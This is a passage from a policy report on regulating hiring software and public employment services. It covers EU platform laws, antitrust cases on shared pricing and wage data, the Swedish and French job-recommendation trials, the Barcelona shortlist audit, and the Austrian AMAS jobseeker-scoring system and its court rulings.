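The DSA also gives researchers a legal route to a platform's internal data, which the researchers in the pymetrics study did not have. An academic applies to a national regulator, shows that she is independent of commercial interests, discloses her funding and explains which risk she wants to study. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform can ask for changes to protect security or trade secrets, but it can't refuse outright. A researcher might, for instance, seek LinkedIn's data on how often recruiters' searches show women and men with similar profiles. The detailed rules took effect only in October 2025.

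The DSA has produced some results so far. In 2024 civil society groups complained that advertisers could target LinkedIn users by sensitive traits, using the LinkedIn groups they had joined. The European Commission asked LinkedIn for information, and LinkedIn switched off this kind of targeting in the EU. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. *EU Big Tech Laws* (de Streel, 2026) concludes that the DSA has brought more transparency and more ways to appeal against platforms' content decisions, but it relies on the Commission's own list of changes. None of these results shows whether more suitable people got jobs.

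A vendor that scores résumés falls outside the EU's Digital Services Act however many people it scores, because the law defines a platform as a service that stores information and disseminates it to the public. Extending the Act's risk assessment to such vendors would be worthwhile, since it is the only duty in the rules discussed here that covers effects on a whole population. But platforms decide what to look for and pay their own auditors, and New York City's audit law has the same weaknesses. A version for hiring should specify what to measure, such as the number of applicants who were screened by several of a vendor's clients and rejected by all of them.

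The Digital Markets Act (DMA) deals with market power. The Commission has designated seven companies as "gatekeepers" for 23 services, including Microsoft for LinkedIn. De Streel counts 22 obligations and prohibitions in the act. Gatekeepers may not rank their own products above competitors' or tie one core service to another, and they must let users take their data elsewhere. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting how app developers could direct customers to offers outside its store. It fined Meta €200 million for making users choose between paying and accepting personalised advertisements.

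The DMA's method of choosing gatekeepers would suit hiring better than a plain size threshold. The law presumes that a company above certain size thresholds is a gatekeeper, but the company can rebut this. Microsoft did so for Bing, a large search engine that few people depend on. The Commission can also designate a service below the thresholds, as it did with Apple's iPad software because users and developers were locked in. A hiring regulator could start with a vendor's share of applications in a trade, then look at whether applicants had alternatives.

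### Whether the platform laws are utility regulation

De Streel argues that the DMA and DSA together may be an emerging form of utility regulation, although neither mentions public utilities. He sorts the traditional regulatory tools into four groups and checks the EU laws against each. The DMA covers access and fair treatment well, as the DSA does consumer protection and risk reduction. The right to a basic service exists only in part, through the options without profiling. Rules on market structure are mostly missing, and the Commission can consider breaking up a gatekeeper only after at least three violations in eight years.

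His argument supports those who want to regulate hiring vendors like utilities, because it shows that a government can impose individual duties without setting prices or guaranteeing everyone a service. Applicants don't buy the vendors' services, so a guaranteed price wouldn't help them. They could benefit from fair treatment, protection from errors and supervision of the vendors, and the EU has imposed similar duties on companies that aren't monopolies in the traditional sense. Rahman's conditions for infrastructure help to decide which vendors should have these duties.

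Access duties are harder to apply to hiring. De Streel cites the law professor Christopher Yoo, who found that such duties work best when the product is standardised, the connections are simple, the technology is stable, the network is already in place and demand is steady. Moving an application from one tracking system to another comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, since names, dates and job titles can go in standard fields. Scoring meets almost none of them, because vendors measure different things, change their models often, and would have to agree on what a score means before anyone could transfer it.

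De Streel also warns that choosing how far to open a digital platform is extremely difficult. In hiring, a reasonable first step would be to let any scoring product connect to a dominant tracking system on equal terms. This would help competing vendors and employers directly. It would help applicants only if employers then chose different products and those products made different mistakes.

### Employers that pool data through one vendor

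A vendor with many clients could use what it learns from one to advise another. Credit-reporting law may impose duties on a vendor for doing this, and competition law may forbid the practice altogether, as recent American cases about rents show.

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Justice Department and several states sued the company, alleging that it used private lease data from landlords to recommend rents to their competitors. Tenants who compared buildings were then choosing between landlords whose prices were based on the same data. In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement under which RealPage would stop using competitors' private data to recommend rents. It could train its models on such data only if the data was at least a year old.

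Companies do not break antitrust law just by sharing a supplier. In 2025 the federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled against guests of Las Vegas hotels that had licensed the same pricing software. The guests had not shown that these licences in themselves restrained trade, and they did not allege that the software passed one hotel's confidential information to another.

The nearest equivalent in hiring is software that recommends pay. Suppose a hospital pays its nurses $40 an hour and would normally offer $42 to fill ten vacancies with nurses from other hospitals. If every hospital in the city uses the same vendor, and its software recommends that the others match the offer the same day, no nurse has a reason to move. The hospital's wage bill rises, but its vacancies remain unfilled. It soon learns to keep pay at $40, as do the others, without needing to discuss it.

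Competing employers have already shared wage data through less advanced tools. In 2022 the Justice Department sued three poultry processors and a consultancy that had collected wage data from competing companies and shared it among them. The processors agreed to pay $84.8 million. In January 2025 the department and the FTC issued guidelines warning employers that exchanging pay information through a third party's algorithm can also be illegal.

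Screening is different, because a low score doesn't set a price. If 50 employers each buy the same software in the hope of better hires, they have probably not agreed on anything, and an applicant whom all 50 reject would have a weak competition claim. The competition risk is greater if the software ranks an applicant lower because she works for another client, since the clients would then have something close to an agreement not to hire each other's staff. Regulators could detect this by changing only the name of the current employer on a test CV.

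Pooling has benefits beyond the gain in accuracy that Hedden and Raghavan found in simulations. A vendor that knew how its clients' hires turned out could correct its models sooner. The RealPage settlement suggests a workable compromise. Vendors could learn from pooled results that are at least a year old and no longer identify anyone, but would have to keep current pay offers and information about individual applicants separate for each employer. This would also protect applicants from the shared records that worry Ajunwa, though it would stop a vendor from reusing test results to save an applicant's time.

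### Which duties each model could supply

A law on hiring vendors could combine duties from several of these models:

| Duty | Credit reporting | Airline booking | Banking | EU platform laws | Competition law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let applicants see and correct their files | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Name the employers that received a report | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Disclose how the software ranks people | No | Yes | No | Yes, in outline | No |
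| Avoid favouring the vendor's own products | No | Yes | No | Yes, for gatekeepers | Sometimes |
| Test for disruption and report serious faults | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Give independent researchers data | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Keep competing employers' data apart | No | No | No | No | Yes, for sensitive data such as pay |
| Count people whom many employers reject | No | No | No | Only if the law names it as a risk | No |

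## Public employment services and a state-run alternative

Rules borrowed from credit reporting or banking would leave hiring software in private hands. Governments can also do some of the matching themselves, and most already run a public employment service, a state body that matches jobseekers with vacancies and charges them nothing. Sweden's service lists nearly every vacancy in the country, and a trial of its automatic recommendations raised employment slightly. Austria's service built a system that sorted jobseekers by their predicted chances of finding work, but had to delete it when the data protection authority banned it. The evidence for showing jobseekers vacancies is better than the evidence for scoring them.

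### From labour exchanges to job sites

In May 1909 Winston Churchill, then in charge of Britain's Board of Trade, asked Parliament to set up labour exchanges, offices where employers could list vacancies and workers could register for them (Hansard, *HC Deb 20 May 1909 vol 5 cc580-2*, 1909). He wanted the Board to control the exchanges to make the system national and uniform, according to the newspaper report *Labour Exchanges Bill* (Papers Past). The Act that followed protected workers who refused a job because of a strike or because it paid less than the local rate, so the state could not use the exchanges to break strikes or push down wages.

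The United States built its public employment service during the Depression. The Wagner-Peyser Act of 1933 gave federal money to states that ran free employment offices and met national standards, and it still helps pay for public job centres.

In 1919, the International Labour Organization (ILO), now the UN agency that sets labour standards, adopted its first convention on unemployment, which required ratifying countries to set up free public employment agencies under a central authority. A 1933 convention aimed to abolish agencies that charged fees for profit, and a 1948 convention required a free national employment service. In 1997, the ILO accepted private agencies in Convention 181 but still barred them from charging workers, directly or indirectly. Countries can allow exceptions for certain groups of workers or services after consulting unions and employers. It is unclear whether the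 ban covers a professional network that sells subscriptions to jobseekers. The United States has ratified neither the 1948 nor the 1997 convention.

Private intermediaries came to dominate for several reasons, though it is hard to say how much each contributed. According to *Labour Exchange Act 1909*, on the teaching site Schools History, British employers did not have to use the labour exchanges, and many employers and unions opposed them, so some jobs never appeared there. The exchanges also began paying unemployment benefit in 1913, which probably led employers to see them as a source of unemployed workers rather than of people who might change jobs.

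Courts and legislators then opened the market. Germany had given its public employment office a monopoly on placing workers. In 1991, in a case brought by two recruitment consultants, the European Court of Justice held that a state may not maintain such a monopoly if the office is plainly unable to meet demand, in that case for executives. Online job boards arrived a few years later and could list vacancies nationwide without a network of offices, which had been the public services' main advantage.

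### Public recommendations and their results

Sweden shows that a public employment service can still be central to the job market. Its job board, Platsbanken, is free for employers and jobseekers. In the last quarter of 2019 it held 92,858 openings, compared with an official estimate of 96,569 vacancies nationwide. Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot (2023) worked with the service to build and test a system that recommends vacancies, which they describe in *How can AI improve search and matching*.

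The system learns only from which advertisements people open. It describes each jobseeker and each vacancy with 128 numbers, chosen so that people who open the same advertisements get similar numbers. The match between jobseeker $i$ and vacancy $j$ is

$$M(i,j)=\sum_{k=1}^{128}X_{ik}\,Y_{jk}$$

where $X_{ik}$ and $Y_{jk}$ are their $k$-th numbers. With two numbers instead of 128, a jobseeker at (0.9, 0.2) would score 0.74 with a vacancy at (0.8, 0.1) and 0.27 with one at (0.1, 0.9). The site shows her the highest-scoring vacancies that she has not yet opened. It needs to know at least three vacancies that she opened in the past month, so it cannot help someone who has just started looking.

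From April 2021 to March 2022, the researchers randomly chose which of 1.9 million users saw recommendations and which of 605,000 vacancies could appear in them. Users who saw recommendations had 0.65% higher employment. If half of the comparison group had jobs, that would be about three more people in work per thousand. The effect of recommending a particular vacancy was about twice as large for young, unemployed or less educated people. An undated abstract by Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot gives a similarly small overall gain of 0.6%.

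The trial also measured whether recommendations sent more people after the same jobs. Recommending a vacancy raised a user's chance of working there by about 2%, after allowing for what happened to other applicants. The extra applications alone would have raised it by 3.1%, but they were for jobs the users were less likely to get, which reduced the gain by about one point. Crowding reduced it by only about 0.05 points. The researchers found no significant increase in hiring by employers.

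Behaghel, Gurgand and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce crowding directly. They worked with the French employment service, now France Travail, and its website La Bonne Boîte, which points jobseekers to workplaces that are likely to hire. They randomised about 800,000 jobseekers and 40,000 workplaces, and chose recommendations that steered some people away from occupations with too many applicants. Jobseekers became more likely to be hired by the workplaces recommended to them, and the researchers estimate that total hiring also rose.

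General job-search advice has done less well. *Can a Website Bring Unemployment Down* reports on a trial of Bob Emploi, a French website that offers such tips, with 212,277 people. The trial found no effect on employment over 18 months. AMSE, the economics school at Aix-Marseille University, concludes that such a site can at best complement public services.

A national system also has to work when everybody uses it. *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice* (Altmann, Glenny and colleagues, 2022) found that recommending occupations to jobseekers in Denmark was highly effective in regions where fewer than half of them received the advice. Le Barbanchon and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that people who get advice may displace others. Sweden's recommendations may avoid this problem because they name different vacancies for different people, whereas advice to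 consider nursing directs everyone who receives it to the same occupation.

### When the public service buys its software

Analysts at Barcelona's public employment agency, Barcelona Activa, draw up shortlists for employers by searching a candidate database on TalentClue, a private vendor's platform. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examined about 497,000 records from 2017 to 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. The agency could not see how TalentClue matched or ranked people, or whether the vendor had tested it for bias. It also kept no record of the keywords its analysts used, or of their use of the platform's sex and age filters.

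Overall, women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, but they were shortlisted less often than men for some types of job. For jobs paying €15,000 to €24,000, analysts shortlisted 7.43% of women and 9.45% of men, an impact ratio of 0.79. The ratio was 0.76 for full-time jobs, and there was no gap for the lowest-paid jobs. Nobody aged 55 or over appeared in the records, although this group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The agency may have excluded them, or someone may have removed their records when preparing the data.

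The records lack candidates' qualifications and experience, so the audit cannot show whether the software, the analysts or differences between candidates caused the gaps. Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas, an auditing firm, and recommends continuous monitoring, a service that firms like hers could sell. Even so, the audit clearly shows that a public agency that buys hiring software without a right to inspect it knows as little about it as a private employer does.

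The Flemish employment service, VDAB, predicts which jobseekers risk long-term unemployment. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier study of its tool. The tool was more accurate than a simple rule but more often wrongly marked people of non-Belgian origin, disabled people and older people as high-risk. Such an error mainly wastes the service's time if it leads to an earlier call from an adviser, but it harms the jobseeker if it closes off training.

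### How Austria scored its jobseekers

Austria's public employment service, the AMS, began work in 2016 on a system called AMAS. It tested the system from late 2018 and planned to make it compulsory for its advisers from January 2021. The system used a jobseeker's age group, sex, citizenship group, education, health limitations, care duties, occupation and work history, along with the local job market and the time since registration. In the published version, each characteristic has a weight $b$, and the score is

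$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_1x_1+\dots+b_nx_n)}}$$

where $x$ is 1 if the characteristic applies and 0 if not. The AMS used one set of weights for the chance of finding work soon and another for the longer term. Separate versions for people with different work histories and lengths of unemployment brought the total to 96 models. The scores put people into three groups:

| Group | Predicted chance | Planned support |
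|---|---|---|
| High | Over 66% chance of at least 90 days' work in the next seven months | Less, with an emphasis on quick placement |
| Medium | Everyone else | The full range, including expensive training |
| Low | Under 25% chance of at least 180 days' work in the next two years | Less, and no expensive specialised training |

Critics objected most to the weight for sex. The AMS's contractor published an example formula in which being a woman lowered the sum by 0.14 and care duties counted only for women. The AMS replied that the model reflected the "harsh reality" of the job market and that care duties had little effect on men's prospects.

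The weight can help or hurt women, depending on their score. A man with a score of 67% would go into the high group, while a woman with the same record would score 64% and go into the medium group, which got the most help. If the long-term model used the same weight, a man at 26% would stay in the medium group, while a woman with the same record would fall to 23% and lose access to the expensive training. The weight would then hurt the women with the weakest prospects.

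The main critique, *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*, also warned of a feedback loop. If people with low scores get less training, fewer of them find work, and the next version of the model predicts that similar people are unlikely to find work. The critique linked the design to pressure on the AMS to handle more jobseekers without a larger budget. It also noted that the AMS could have used data on employers' hiring behaviour but built the model around jobseekers' characteristics, which made unemployment look like a personal failing.

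The AMS reported that 80% to 91% of the predictions it had checked were correct, but published figures for only a few of the 96 models. Achterhold and colleagues rebuilt the model for young adults from its published weights and applied it to 678 people under 25 who had registered in Vienna in 2014. It classified 67% of the people in their test data correctly. Half of those it predicted would find work soon did not, and it identified only 15% of those who did. On these figures, predicting that nobody would find work soon would have been right just as often. The model also wrongly put women into the high group, which got less help, more often than it did men.

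The test sample was small, and the researchers had only a simplified version of the model. People under 25 would have kept full support whatever their score, so such errors would have done them little harm. The result casts doubt on the AMS's accuracy figures but does not show how well the system worked for older jobseekers.

### What the authority and the courts decided

In August 2020 Austria's data protection authority banned the system from 1 January 2021 unless the AMS had a suitable legal basis by then. It argued that the law did not authorise this kind of profiling, and that advisers might simply adopt the scores. The case then went through three rulings:

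1. In December 2020 the Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban because advisers had the final say.
2. In December 2023 the top administrative court overturned that judgment. Its ruling, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023), accepted that the law let the AMS process the data. But under the EU's SCHUFA judgment, a score that largely determines a decision can itself count as one. The lower court had not established how much the AMAS score determined, so it had to hear the case again.
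3. On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for the AMS again. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, it found that advisers had to interview each jobseeker and could change the score, and that the software could not overwrite their changes. The AMS also trained its advisers and could track how often they departed from the scores.

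The AMS algorithm no longer exists, although Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) takes the ruling to support its continued use. The ban also covered storing the data, so in autumn 2020 the AMS deleted everything it had developed, at a loss of about €2.5 million. VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm* reports that the head of the AMS, Johannes Kopf, said it would not revive the project.

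Austria's public employment service, the AMS, introduced a scoring system before settling whether the law allowed it, and lost its investment even though it eventually won in court. The courts based their decision on what advisers were supposed to do, and did not rule on whether the predictions were good enough to justify giving some people less training. A law authorising such a system could require an independent accuracy test before the system is used, with the results published for each group of jobseekers.

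### Four forms of public provision

The public option that Rahman favours, a state-run competitor to private services, could take four forms in hiring:

| Form | Privacy | Quality | Political control | Risk of one gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public job board | Searches reveal who wants to leave a job | Small gains in large trials | Ministers could favour some employers | Low if employers can advertise elsewhere |
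| Open standards for skills and vacancies | Little personal data | Depends on regular updates | A committee decides which skills count | Low |
| Test results that applicants hold | The applicant decides who sees them, but employers may insist | Depends on the test | The state chooses the tests | Moderate |
| Public screening model | Needs the most data | One model's errors reach every user | High | High |

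A public job board is supported by the best evidence, and it does not reject applicants. Its main danger is its link with unemployment benefit. An official who could see which recommendations a claimant had ignored might cut her benefit as a result, making the recommendations in effect compulsory. The law should therefore keep the board's records from benefit officials as well as employers. Sweden already limits how its public employment service can use its data. The researchers could link searches to employment records for the trial, but the service could not use those records to choose its recommendations.

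Open standards would let applicants enter their history once, in fields that every vendor's software reads the same way. Ana, the accountant, would not have had her CV misread, because no program would have had to infer the dates. The European Commission publishes a common list, ESCO, with about 3,000 occupations and nearly 14,000 skills. A standard can be too crude, however. AMAS recorded education on a three-point scale and sorted occupations into production and services, which leaves out most of what an employer would want to know. Software that reads only the standard fields would also miss any skill not on the list.

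If applicants held their own test results, as they do with language certificates, they would take a supervised test once and decide which employers could see the result. Under pymetrics's system, the vendor controlled the results. Controlling their results would help applicants less than it seems, though, because if those with good results show them, employers will assume that the others did badly. A bad result could then count against someone with every employer. Allowing retakes and accepting several different tests for the same job would reduce that risk.

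A public screening model would score applicants for any employer that wanted it. The United States tried something similar in the 1980s, when its public employment service encouraged state offices to refer jobseekers to employers on the basis of one aptitude test. Average scores differed between racial groups, so the offices ranked people within their own group. The Justice Department objected, and in 1989 a National Academy of Sciences committee found that the test predicted job performance less well than the service had claimed. The Labor Department moved to suspend the programme in 1990, and in 1991 Congress banned adjusting employment test scores by race. An agency running a public model today would face the same choice between large gaps in scores and unlawful adjustments, and each new government could change the decision.

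Hedden and Raghavan's argument that one accurate algorithm can serve everyone well is strongest for a public model, which could combine several methods and publish its results. But employers would have a strong reason to adopt a free official score, and a court might treat its use as evidence that they had acted reasonably. Private vendors would struggle to compete, and anyone the model misjudged would have few places left to apply. Unlike a vendor, the state also holds people's health and benefit records. Austrian law forbids the AMS to pass health data to employers, but a score calculated from that data could reveal some of it.

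If a government wanted to try a public model anyway, it could start with its own vacancies. Before any private employer relied on the model, the government could run the experiment that Bana suggested, letting a random share of low-scoring applicants through.
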